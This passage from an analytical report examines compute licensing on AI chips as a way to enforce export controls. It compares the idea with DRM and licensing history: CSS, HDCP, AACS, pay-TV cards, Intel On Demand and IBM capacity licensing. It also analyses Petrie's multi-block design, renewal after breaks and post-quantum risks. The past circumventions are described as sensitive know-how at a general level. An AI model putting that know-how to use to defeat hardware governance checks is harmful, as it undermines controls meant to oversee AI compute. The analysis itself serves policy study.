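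It is less clear whether gamers got more cards. In its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, Nvidia reported that over 80% of that generation's gaming cards shipped between May and July 2021 had the limiter. This figure doesn't show who bought the cards, though TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took it to suggest that most went to gamers. Nvidia had forecast $400 million in sales of its special mining cards that quarter but sold only $266 million, so miners did not switch to them as much as it had hoped.

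A compute license would be easier to enforce in one respect. The limiter had to detect mining so that it could slow it without slowing games, and software can defeat such a test by hiding its purpose. A license that counts clock cycles treats all work the same. The penalty would also be much heavier, since the RAND version of offline licensing would leave an unlicensed chip with 1% of its speed, whereas a limited card still mined at half speed. That makes the license a stronger deterrent, but it also makes breaking the license worth far more.

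Nvidia still sells cards whose performance it limits for one kind of work. The RTX 5090D, which Nvidia introduced for China in January 2025 to comply with US export rules, has the same clock speeds, memory and number of general-purpose cores as the ordinary RTX 5090. TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025) reported that only its AI performance was lower, and that its speed at ray tracing, a technique for drawing realistic light, was unchanged.

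### Intel On Demand

Writers on AI governance often cite Intel On Demand as evidence that chip licensing is practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a real-world precedent. In April 2026, Ansari cited RAND's comparison of offline licensing with Intel On Demand, which was supposed to be commercially viable, although Intel had apparently given it up by then.

Around 2010 Intel sold a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6950, whose buyers could pay for a code that unlocked more memory cache and an extra performance feature. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* reports that the reaction was hostile and that Intel soon dropped the scheme. Intel returned to the idea for servers in 2021 and launched On Demand in January 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon processors. Customers could pay once to activate a feature permanently or pay based on usage.

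The features were accelerators, small circuits inside the processor for jobs such as compressing data, balancing network traffic or searching databases held in memory. Intel described the system to ServeTheHome as an online service for ordering licenses and a program on the customer's machine that installed them. An authorizer might deliver compute licenses in roughly the same way.

At the launch, HPCwire's *Intel's rental service on chips could face buyer backlash* (2023) compared the service to renting a film and questioned whether buyers would accept it. Many did not, because the accelerators were already inside the processor and they felt that Intel was charging them twice for the same silicon. TechSpot's *Intel has abandoned controversial On Demand processor technology* reported that on November 10, 2025, Intel archived the public code that supported the service. Intel also removed most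 of the related documents from its website, and the newer Xeon 6 processors do not include On Demand. The service lasted less than three years, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* doubted that it had ever become popular.

On Demand shows that a large chipmaker can build feature licenses into server processors and deliver them to customers. It is poor evidence about how long such a lock would hold, because hardly anyone had a reason to attack it. A Xeon without the extra features was still a complete processor, and a customer who wanted more could pay Intel or buy from a competitor. Compute licensing would switch off a chip's main function for people who often have no legal way to buy another. The commercial failure of On Demand is still relevant, because buyers resented a lock on hardware they had paid for, even when it limited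 only optional parts.

### Mainframe capacity that customers pay to switch on

For more than two decades, IBM has charged customers to unlock processing capacity already installed in their machines, a practice Intel could not sustain for three years. IBM's mainframes are large, very reliable computers that banks, airlines and governments use for tasks such as handling payments and bookings. IBM commonly delivers a mainframe with more processors than the customer has paid for. When the customer needs more capacity, IBM supplies an authorization that switches on some of the idle processors, either permanently or for a short time, such as during a busy season or after a disaster at another site. Much of the software is also priced by use, and the customer regularly reports to IBM how much capacity it used.

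The customers are few, and IBM knows them all. A bank that ran unlicensed capacity would break a contract with a company that can audit it, and would have to hide this from its own auditors and staff. It also depends on IBM for the operating system, security updates, spare parts and engineers. Nobody else can supply most of these for a current machine, so a customer that cheated would risk the systems it runs on to save part of one bill. Customers can also get the capacity by paying for it, and IBM has an interest in setting a price they will accept.

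The scheme faced one serious commercial challenge. IBM charges less for using certain specialized processors, which it reserves for particular kinds of work. In 2009 a Texas company, Neon Enterprise Software, began selling a program called zPrime that let customers cut their software bills by running much more of their ordinary work on those processors, on machines they already owned. Neon and IBM sued each other, and the dispute ended in 2011 with Neon withdrawing the product. Customers had not needed to break any strong lock, and IBM's legal position restored the rule.

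Some of these conditions also hold for AI chips. A small number of cloud companies and AI developers buy a large share of the data-center chips, sign contracts with the suppliers, and rely on Nvidia for software and support. For these buyers, a fairly modest lock backed by contracts and audits might last as long as IBM's has. But a laboratory with smuggled chips, the kind of user an export rule is meant to stop, has no contract to lose, doesn't expect an audit, and may already be managing without the manufacturer's support. It also can't pay for a license, because the rule exists to deny it one.

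### License servers

Business software uses the same mixture of technical checks and contracts. An engineering firm might buy ten licenses for a design program that fifty people use occasionally. The firm runs a license server, which assigns a license to each person who opens the program and releases it when the program closes. If all ten are in use, the next person has to wait.

Nvidia sells some of its data-center software this way. Its virtual GPU software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a server and runs progressively slower if it cannot get one. A customer who uses the whole GPU directly does not need a license, because the license covers the sharing software.

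Microsoft's volume activation, for organizations with many Windows computers, resembles a compute license even more closely because the permission expires. An organization can run its own activation server, which activates each computer for 180 days. Each computer tries to renew its activation every week, so it stays activated through a short server outage. For years people have circulated programs that imitate this server, which Microsoft's security software flags as unwanted. Imitation is possible because the genuine server belongs to the customer and works without Microsoft's involvement, and its design gave it no secret that an imitator could not also obtain. Microsoft can tolerate this because the large companies that pay for most of these licenses have contracts, and by using an imitation server they would risk an audit and an infected network to save a modest sum.

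When a server only answers yes or no, an attacker can target either the answer or the code that acts on it. An impostor may be able to supply the answer. Offline licensing prevents this, provided that the authorizer keeps its private key safe, because the chip accepts only signed answers to a number it has just generated. The code that reads the answer and decides whether to continue runs on the user's own computer, and if the user can remove it, the answer no longer matters. *Thwarting Piracy* (2022) traces the wide circulation of pirated copies of programs such as Photoshop to checks that ran on the user's machine, which led software companies to move the checks to remote servers. Moving only the check still leaves the complete program on the user's machine, including the code that acts on the answer, which the user may be able to remove.

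The protection is much stronger if the server supplies something the program needs to work. *Integration Checker of JAVA P2P distributed System with Auto Source Code Composition* (2016) gives a small example, in which software runs on many users' computers and reports to a central server. The software is easy to take apart, so a user can remove the check for tampering. But the server also supplies parts that the program needs to continue, and it sends them only to computers that have passed the check, so a user who removes the check is left with an incomplete program.

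This works only as long as the missing part stays scarce. If the server sends everyone the same file, one paying customer can save it and pass it on, and the protection again depends on preventing people from copying content. The server has to send something different each time, or do part of the work itself and return only the results, as online game servers do when they keep track of the shared world.

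An AI accelerator needs nothing from outside to multiply numbers. A license check therefore only returns a yes or no, and however well the license is signed, its strength depends on how hard it is to remove the circuit or firmware that acts on that answer. This is why Petrie's later design spreads thousands of separate checks across the chip. Owners do need some things from the chipmaker over the years, mainly new drivers and software for new kinds of AI model. The chipmaker could withhold these from unlicensed chips, as IBM could withhold what it supplied from a customer that broke its contract. But a chip without new software would keep working and only gradually fall behind, and a laboratory with good engineers could write much of that software itself. Cloud customers depend on the supplier most, since they receive only the results and the chip stays in the provider's building.

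## One break for every copy, or one for each device

If an owner of 10,000 AI chips manages to remove the license check from one of them, how much that matters depends on whether the method is a class break, meaning one that would also work on the other 9,999. A class break is like copying a hotel's master key, which opens every room, instead of picking the lock of one room.

### Why a film needs only one break

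In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share files, from lending discs to friends to the big sharing networks of the time. They assumed that some buyers of any widely sold film or program will be able to copy it, that people will copy whatever interests them, and that fast connections link those people. Under these assumptions, any popular film will leak.

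The same paper classified protections by whether breaking one copy helps an attacker break the others. A protection is "BOBE-weak" (for "break once, break everywhere") if what the attacker learns from one copy works on all the others, and "BOBE-strong" if that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Biddle and colleagues thought most commercial systems were BOBE-weak.

With films, even a BOBE-strong lock fails, because whoever breaks the first player can share every film it can play. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten called this "break once, infringe anywhere" in *DarkNet* (2002), a post on his blog Freedom to Tinker. The Microsoft researchers allowed one exception. Even BOBE-weak protection would work very well if people could share files only within small, isolated groups, because each group would have to find the break for itself.

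Nobody can copy an unlocked AI chip, so "infringe anywhere" does not apply to compute licenses, but "break everywhere" still does. Biddle and colleagues also thought it was easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, whereas a film player must also keep a secret. That is mildly encouraging for compute licenses, although the researchers added that attackers had broken every software protection deployed up to then.

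### CSS: every player held the keys to every disc

The Microsoft researchers' main example of a BOBE-weak system was CSS, the lock on film DVDs. The studios would not release their films on DVD without protection, so the electronics and computer industries developed CSS in mid-1996. Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM* that they designed it in a rush and added it at the last minute.

CSS encrypted the film, and each licensed player contained "player keys" that could unlock it. A disc had to work in every brand of player, so the keys from any one player could unlock any disc on sale. Manufacturers had to promise to keep their keys confidential, but one careless manufacturer could compromise the whole system.

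The designers also kept the keys short, at 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible keys, to comply with US export rules. According to Anderson, poor design reduced the effective length to only 16 bits, or about 65,000 possibilities, and people knew that CSS was vulnerable by the time the first DVDs went on sale.

The public break came in September 1999, about three years after the electronics industry introduced the DVD. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounted the history in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001). Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met on the internet extracted the keys from a licensed player program for Windows. He seems to have wanted to play DVDs on Linux, an operating system for which no licensed player existed. The result was DeCSS, a free program that removed the protection from a DVD and saved the film as an ordinary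 file. By the end of the year, hundreds of websites were offering it.

The studios won their American case against Eric Corley, a magazine publisher who had posted the program, but Anderson thinks the lawsuits only spread it further. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and put it into songs. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but the courts acquitted him. The break had taken three people some time, and it worked on every DVD then in the shops.

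### HDCP: different keys from one master

HDCP, which Intel presented in February 2000, appeared to avoid this mistake because every device had its own private key. It encrypts high-definition video on the cable between, for instance, a disc player and a television, and lets each device check that the other is licensed.

In *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), Felten explained how HDCP keys work. A central authority holds one master key and uses it to calculate each device's private key from that device's public number. When two devices connect, they exchange public numbers, and each combines the other's number with its own private key. Because both private keys came from the same master key, the devices get the same result, which they use to encrypt the video. A company without a license cannot create a private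 key that works.

The master key is a table of 1,600 secret numbers. The devices combined their numbers using only addition, a weakness that meant each private key revealed some simple equations about the master key. Someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and differ by two can work out both numbers, and the same kind of algebra works for 1,600 numbers if there are enough equations. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001), in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, showed that the keys of 40 suitable devices would reveal the master key. Anyone who had it could eavesdrop on any connection, impersonate any device and create new keys that were not on any list of banned keys.

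So giving each device a different secret is not enough. If the authority calculates them all from one master secret, and an attacker can run the calculation backwards, the devices still share a secret.

The designers could have avoided this. Felten pointed out in CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) that a well-known method did the same job without producing equations that anyone knows how to solve, but it needed more circuitry. The designers were limited to 10,000 gates (the basic logic circuits of a chip), and Crosby and colleagues estimated that a sounder design would have taken about 30,000. The difference was tiny compared with the tens of millions of gates in a leading microprocessor of the time.

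In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online. Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. It is not clear whether that person calculated the key from device keys, as the cryptographers had described, or obtained it some other way.

### Why nine years passed

Recovering the master key was not hard enough to explain the delay between the 2001 paper and the leak. In August 2001, Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had independently found a way to recover the key, told IT World Canada (2001) that an expert would need about 50 HDCP displays and two weeks.

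Fear of the law explains a little of it. Ferguson refused to publish the details because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, forbids circumventing copy protection, and because the authorities had arrested a Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov, the month before. But Crosby and colleagues published their paper in November, and after that anyone who wanted the master key knew how to get it.

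A better explanation is that for most of the nine years hardly anyone had a use for it. In August 2001 no HDCP displays were on sale. Five years later, Felten wrote in CITP's *HDCP* that uncompressed high-definition video produced data too fast for a pirate to record affordably. Copying the film from the disc, where it was already compressed, was much easier, and by 2008 attackers had defeated both protections on Blu-ray discs. Felten suspected that the industry had seen no point in paying to make HDCP stronger when the other protections were weaker.

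The leak of the HDCP master key changed little. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quoted a report that HDCP, unlike CSS, required special hardware, so the likely danger was black-market devices rather than a free program that anyone could download. According to TechSpot, an Intel spokesperson said that several hundred licensed companies would keep using HDCP and that the law offered remedies against anyone selling a device based on the key. Felten called HDCP "a dead letter" as a security system but expected most consumers to notice no difference.

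Felten had also predicted in 2006 that publication of the master key was "virtually certain to happen in the next few years." His forecast was much better than Doherty's ten years for BD+, but cryptographers had already found the flaw, so Felten only had to guess when somebody would care enough to use it. A similar flaw in a compute license could not be expected to go unused for nine years, because restricted chips are most valuable when they are new.

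### A secret for each chip, or none

The remedy for a shared secret is to give every device its own secret, chosen at random rather than calculated from a master secret. Biddle and colleagues made a related point about pay television, where a broadcaster loses more from a leaked key when more customers share it.

Suppose an attacker wants to unlock 10,000 chips, and extracting a secret from one chip costs $20,000 (a figure invented for this example). Extraction would cost $20,000 in total if all the chips share one secret, and $200 million if each chip has its own.

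| How many chips share a secret | Secrets the attacker must extract | Total cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | $20,000 | $2 |
| Each batch of 1,000 | 10 | $200,000 | $20 |
| None | 10,000 | $200 million | $20,000 |

Giving each chip its own secret makes the attack 10,000 times as expensive, but the billion-dollar project that Petrie treats as the main opponent could still afford the $200 million. The project would also have to equip and staff dozens of laboratory benches without anyone noticing, because one bench would need 27 years if each extraction took a day. Rohlf asks for costs like these, which grow with the number of chips.

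A chip that holds no secret at all is better still. In offline licensing, the chip stores only a public key, so an attacker must alter the chip itself, find a mistake in its design, or target the authorizer.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

The main proposal for making the chip laborious to change is Petrie's 2025 design, which has thousands of separate license checks. Each check has its own small circuit, which Petrie calls a security block, and each block keeps its own usage allowance.

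Each block also does a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as an addition or the routing of data. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When the block's allowance runs out, the switch stops working and the chip's results are wrong. The block's security circuits can sit beside the circuits that do this work, so tampering with one risks damaging the other.

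Petrie would have an ordinary controller on the chip collect the random numbers from all the blocks and bring the licenses back to them. The controller would need no special protection, because an attacker who took it over could stop it from delivering licenses but could not forge one.

The blocks are small. Petrie cites a compact circuit for checking signatures that uses about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator and the other parts add comparatively little, so Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

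Petrie argues that this arrangement reverses the attacker's usual advantage. In most computer security the attacker has to succeed only once, but here the attacker has to succeed thousands of times on the same chip without ruining it. If each attempt is independent and has a chance *p* of defeating one block cleanly, the chance of defeating *k* blocks is *p*ᵏ. An attacker who succeeds 99.9% of the time, which would be remarkable for work on circuits this small, would get through all 10,000 blocks on about one chip in 22,000. Petrie also writes that disabling most of the blocks might be enough. Even then the attacker would succeed on only about one chip in 150.

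Having many blocks also makes it more likely that an honest owner's chip will have one fail by accident. If one block in a million fails during the chip's life, about 1% of chips will have a dead block, and if one in 100,000 fails, nearly 10% will. Chipmakers already deal with manufacturing defects by switching off the faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest, and could perhaps do the same with dead blocks. But the more dead blocks a chip can tolerate, the fewer an attacker has to defeat. Petrie expects the methods chipmakers use to check other components would keep such faults rare.

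Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors is an estimate, since nobody has built a chip with these blocks. Ansari thinks it "appears tight" and argues that it leaves out much of the circuitry that smart cards and payment terminals need to resist attack. This includes detectors for deliberate electrical disturbances and measures that stop a chip from leaking its secrets through its timing or power use.

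Part of this objection applies less to Petrie's main design than to a smart card, because a block that holds only a public key has no secret to leak. The detectors would still take up space, as would the duplicate counters that Petrie suggests for each block. If a block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of an H100. A chipmaker could spare that much space, but could otherwise use it for more computing. Cutting the number of blocks to 2,000 would bring the share back to 0.5%, but the attacker with a 99.9% success rate would then get through every block on about one chip in seven. HDCP's designers faced a similar choice when they had 10,000 gates and needed 30,000, and they chose the smaller circuit.

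### What all the blocks still have in common

The calculation of *p*ᵏ assumes that each block is a separate problem for the attacker. This is reasonable for physical attacks, which must be repeated on every block, but not for design mistakes, because 10,000 copies of a faulty circuit all have the same fault. If the chance of such a mistake is *q*, the chance that an attacker can defeat the chip is roughly *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ. With thousands of blocks, the second term almost vanishes, leaving *q*, which adding more identical blocks does not reduce.

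Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on the same chip. Some could use other signature methods, including ones that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Others could replace the random number with a counter that only goes up, or use no cryptography and compare part of a long secret list with a copy held by the authorizer. If each of three designs accounted for a third of the blocks, a mistake in one would leave two-thirds of the blocks still enforcing the license. But the chipmaker would have to design and test three circuits instead of one, and some of these alternatives bring secrets back onto the chip.

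The blocks also come from the same factory. Someone who altered the design before production, or the chips during production, could weaken every chip in the run, and Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from states. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. If 1% of the chips had been altered, inspectors would have to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If every chip had been altered, one would be enough, provided the inspectors could recognize the change among 80 billion transistors.

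Finally, every block accepts licenses signed with the authorizer's private key, so adding blocks would not help if someone stole that key. Anderson describes a comparable loss in pay television. Somebody bought a second-hand computer and recovered a broadcaster's deleted subscriber system from its hard disk, including the master keys. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a subscriber's card but ignored the broadcaster's orders to switch off. Attackers can also obtain a key without stealing it. In 2010, a mistake in Sony's signatures let hackers calculate a key for the PlayStation 3.

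Besides having several regulators sign each license, Petrie recommends keeping the signing keys in specially hardened devices and giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one stolen key does not unlock every chip. Using different keys conflicts somewhat with the plan to wire the public key into the circuit, because chips made from the same production templates have the same wiring. A chipmaker would need modified templates for each batch, and if a signing key were stolen, it could not replace the matching public key in chips it had already made.

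A key in constant use is also hard to lock away. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block needed a new license once a week, the authorizer would have to sign 10 billion licenses a week, or more than 16,000 a second. Chips could perhaps combine their requests so that one signature covered many blocks, but each block would then need more circuitry.

The authorizer would have even more to guard if the blocks used shared secrets instead of public keys. Petrie suggests a 256-bit secret for each of these blocks. If all 10 billion blocks in the example used shared secrets, the authorizer's list would fill about 320 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk drive.

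The authorizer must also avoid losing every copy of the key, because chips that can't get new licenses will stop working permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, though each backup is another copy that a thief could target.

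## Repairing a protection after it is broken

An authorizer whose signing key was stolen could make a new one in minutes, but chips already in use would still accept the old key unless something inside them could be changed. Renewability is the ability to restore a protection after a break, which a maker can do by revoking the keys that attackers have learned, updating the software, or replacing the hardware. Revoking keys is usually the cheapest method, but it does not fix the component that leaked them. New hardware can remove the flaw, if someone pays for it and gets it to the owner.

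Each form of repair needs some cooperation from the device's owner, who often prefers the broken version. The maker therefore has to withhold something the owner wants until the repair is in place.

### New keys for Blu-ray and HD DVD

AACS, the main encryption system on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, was designed from the start to allow leaked keys to be revoked. Each player held secret keys, which it combined with a block of data on the disc to unlock the film. If a player's keys leaked, the licensing body could put a different block on later discs that worked for every player except that one.

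Eurocrypt, a European pay-television system, did something similar, and *Copyright and DRM* explains why it is efficient. The broadcaster arranges its keys in a tree, with one master key at the top and one subscriber's card at the end of each branch. Each card holds only the keys on its own path to the top. To cut off one card, the broadcaster replaces the keys on that path and sends the new master key to everyone else, encrypted with keys that the excluded card never had. A tree with ten million cards has about 24 levels, and the change takes roughly two messages a level, or fewer than 50 in total.

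The first HD DVD and Blu-ray discs went on sale in the spring and early summer of 2006. In late December a programmer using the name muslix64 published software that could decrypt HD DVD films, given the right keys. A licensed Windows player program left those keys readable in the computer's memory. The protection on Blu-ray discs was broken the same way in January 2007. In February another hobbyist, known as arnezami, published a key that unlocked every disc released so far in either format.

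In April the licensing body announced that it had revoked the keys of the affected programs, and their makers issued updates. The body's lawyers also demanded that websites take down the general key. In response, users of the news site Digg posted the key so often on May 1 that the site stopped removing it.

Discs with the new block were due in shops on May 22, 2007. About a week earlier SlySoft, the company that later defeated BD+, released a version of its product that could copy them. By the end of May somebody had also posted the new general key online. The studios had waited more than three months for the repair, and it did not stop SlySoft's customers from copying the new discs.

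Revocation worked as its designers intended, and the old keys could not open the new discs. But the updated player programs still ran on the attackers' own computers and had to keep the new keys there, so the attackers could look for them again. Revocation also did not protect films already sold, because nobody could change the block on those discs.

### New cards for satellite television

Pay-television companies expected to lose their secrets, so they kept them in a part that was easy to replace. The set-top box did the heavy computation of unscrambling the picture, while a smart card, a plastic card with a small secure processor, held the secrets and gave the box a new key about every half-second. After a break, the company could mail out new cards without replacing the boxes.

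According to Anderson, a new card cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions were under $20 a month, so operators did not want to issue new cards more than once a year. In the mid-1990s pirates needed only months to copy each new card. By mid-1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards.

Between issues of new cards, the operators used the broadcast signal against unauthorized viewing. They could send an order that shut down the card of a customer who had stopped paying, but hobbyists built "blockers" that kept such orders from reaching the card. Operators had more success broadcasting small programs for the cards to run. A pirate's imitation differed slightly from the real card, so the operator could choose a calculation that the imitation would get wrong, leaving its owner with a scrambled picture.

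In the best-known attack of this kind, on January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American broadcaster DirecTV sent a signal that permanently disabled cards pirates had altered. Over the preceding weeks it had sent the cards pieces of code that did nothing on their own, and the final signal used them. Pirates estimated that the signal destroyed the great majority of altered cards of the targeted model.

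The timing probably increased the damage. Anderson argues that an operator should wait until a pirate has many customers before shutting off the cards, because by then the pirate will have driven out competitors and will lose the trust of many more buyers. Even so, the signal did not end the piracy. Many viewers moved to the next model of card, which pirates also learned to alter.

DirecTV mostly ended large-scale piracy of its signal with a new card, which it introduced in 2002 after spending about $25 million on development. By 2004 it had switched off the older cards. Early on, a student who had worked for a document-copying service sent confidential papers about the new card's design to pirate websites. He was later convicted, and no cheap way of altering the card followed from the leak.

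### Why the cards worked and the keys did not

The new smart card replaced the component that had leaked, whereas AACS changed only the secrets inside the player program. That program ran on an ordinary computer and was about as easy to search in May 2007 as in December 2006. A better smart card could be much harder to open than the last. Anderson writes that the industry eventually built secret encryption methods into the processor's circuits, so that an attacker had to reverse-engineer thousands of gates instead of reading out a program. Only a handful of laboratories could do that, and the industry hired many of them as consultants and watched the rest.

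DirecTV could also withhold new broadcasts, such as a live match, from viewers who kept an old card, but the owner of a film on disc already had everything on the disc. DirecTV controlled the cards, the signal and the customer accounts, while the AACS licensing body depended on many separate manufacturers and could not revoke a popular player without angering the people who had bought it.

Replacing the cards did not guarantee an end to piracy, and pirates copied one card after another from European operators. Each replacement gave the operator another attempt for a few dollars per customer, and this worked once the card was good enough and lawsuits had made the pirate trade dangerous.

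An AI chip has no equivalent of the replaceable card. Designers want the license check inside the chip because an owner could remove a separate part, so replacing the check would mean replacing a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Petrie's 2025 design spreads its checks among the working circuits, which makes them hard to remove but also hard to repair.

### Two repairs that failed

Nintendo released its Switch console in March 2017 with a processor made by Nvidia. In April 2018, independent researchers and hobbyists published a flaw in the first code the processor runs when it starts. Chipmakers put this code in memory that nobody can rewrite, because every later signature check relies on it. This protects the code from attackers, but it also meant Nintendo could not fix the flaw in any console it had already sold, about 17.8 million by the end of March 2018.

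Nintendo put a corrected chip into new consoles from the middle of 2018, and attacking those consoles required installing extra hardware inside them. It eventually sold more than 150 million Switches, so only about one in eight has the original flaw. The share would probably be larger for an AI chip, because its maker sells each design for a shorter time. If sales ran evenly over two years and the corrected version arrived after sixteen months, as it did for the Switch, two-thirds of the chips would have the flaw permanently.

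The other case is a later version of AACS. When 4K Blu-ray discs came out in 2016, the licensing rules for playing them on a PC addressed the weakness of 2006 by requiring player programs to keep their keys inside SGX. This Intel feature stops other software on the computer from reading a protected area of memory. Researchers later found several ways to get secrets out of SGX, and from 2021 Intel left it out of its new desktop processors but kept it for servers.

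People who owned 4K discs and a suitable drive then found that licensed software could not play them on a new computer. CyberLink, which made the main licensed player, advised customers to stay with older processors. Copies of 4K films had been on pirate sites since 2017, so the change mainly hurt people who had paid. The studios had based their repair on a component that another company maintained for its own reasons. A licensing scheme on AI chips would similarly depend on the chipmaker continuing to issue fixes for a design long after sales had ended.

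### Updating the license check on a chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed putting the license check in firmware because that is the quickest way to add one to chips, including those already sold. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that deployment was possible within a year. A check built into the hardware would follow in two to four years. The firmware and hardware checks would use the same kind of license, so regulators could keep the same approval process when the hardware changed.

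The design requires the chip to have a signature check on firmware, rollback protection, and secure non-volatile memory. This memory keeps its contents without power, and the owner cannot easily alter it. It records the licenses already used and holds the chip's identity number.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's public description of the H100 that it has all three, since rollback protection needs secure memory to store the minimum version. The amount of free secure memory is unknown. If that memory can be written only once and each license uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept 100 licenses in its life. Over six years, each license would have to last about 22 days, and weekly licenses would take more than 300 bits. Licenses tied to random numbers would not need a bit for each license.

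Petrie states that the design is open to physical attack unless the hardware is changed. Tamper-evident packaging, unannounced inspections, and a program that pays researchers for reporting flaws would help. Firmware is the better choice if the main worry is mistakes, because an update can correct them, while hardware is better if the main worry is physical attack by an owner with a laboratory.

However, even a software flaw may remain exploitable after the maker fixes it. Rollback protection accepts any genuine release at or above the chip's minimum version. If version 5 has a flaw that version 6 fixes, a chip that has raised its minimum to 6 will reject version 5, but a chip whose owner stopped updating at version 4 will still accept it years later. One bad release is therefore enough to undo the protection, as Nvidia learned from the driver it published by mistake in March 2021. Petrie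 recommends testing each release thoroughly and asking owners to prove by attestation that they have raised the minimum.

Owners who want to stay on good terms with the chipmaker or the government have reasons to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law if possible, or else making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. None of these measures matters much to someone with smuggled chips.

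An expiring license is a form of renewal, and in one respect a better one than the pay-television companies had. They relied mostly on orders to stop, because sending millions of individual permissions took too long, and a blocker could intercept those orders. Blocking messages does not keep a chip running if it needs permission to continue. The authorizer can also require a repair at each renewal by refusing a new license to any chip that has not proved it has the latest firmware.

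Requiring owners to install a correction before they receive their next license works only on chips whose license check still functions. An owner who has already used the flaw to bypass the check doesn't need another license, and an owner who has heard of the flaw can exploit it instead of installing the correction. The authorizer has an advantage only before the flaw becomes known, when every chip in use still needs a license.

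One way to use that period comes from pay television, where companies learned to hide features in their cards that they could switch on later. A chipmaker could likewise include a second, dormant license check of a different design, and an ordinary license could carry the instruction to activate it. Owners would have to accept the new check to keep using their chips. The authorizer would have to make the switch before anyone defeated the original check, so it would need early warning or a fixed schedule for changing checks.

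### When the cryptography itself gets old

Every signature method relies on a mathematical problem that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time. Mathematicians sometimes find a faster solution, and a large enough quantum computer would quickly solve the problems behind several common methods. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the US standards for it.

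On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They stated that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are moving up their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the public cannot tell whether any published design for a compute license uses an affected algorithm.

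Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the same switch. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA's guidance, firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the equipment. Keenan Skelly, who runs the security firm Divergent Labs, said, "You can’t patch your way to post-quantum on that gear."

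If a compute license lock has to hold for eight years from a first sale in 2027, its signature method has to stay secure until 2035. But Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US government has moved up its own deadline for completing the switch to quantum-resistant algorithms, from 2035 to 2030, and that new purchases for national security systems must use them from January 1, 2027.

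Signatures are easier to protect than secrets in one way. Someone can record an encrypted message today and read it years later, but a forged license is useful only while there are chips that will accept it. If the chips could switch to a new signature method in time, that would completely repair a licensing scheme.

In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, so an update could replace both the key and the signature method. But the chip accepts the update because it carries the chipmaker's signature, which the chip checks with something the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. If that signature method is broken, an attacker can sign their own firmware and bypass the license check. Petrie's 2025 design wires the public key into the chip, which protects it from tampering and configuration mistakes but also prevents any update from replacing it. Anyone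 who could calculate the private key from that public key would have the same power as someone who had stolen it.

Using post-quantum signatures from the start is the obvious precaution, but these methods are new. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no working product depended on. In November, the company shared mathematical results on lattices, the structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. It expected the attack to improve, and recommended combining schemes based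 on different kinds of mathematics and making each one quick to replace. The weaknesses announced on December 5 are separate from this work.

It is hard to replace a chip's algorithms quickly. NIST calls the ability to do so "crypto agility", and its definition covers hardware and firmware as well as software. It is easier to combine schemes in advance. A chip could require two signatures on every license, each based on different mathematics. Suppose each method has a 5% chance of failing during the chip's life (a figure invented for this example) and the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.25%. If the chip instead accepted either signature, perhaps to ease the change from old to new, the chance of a usable weakness would be nearly 10%, compared with 5% for one method alone.

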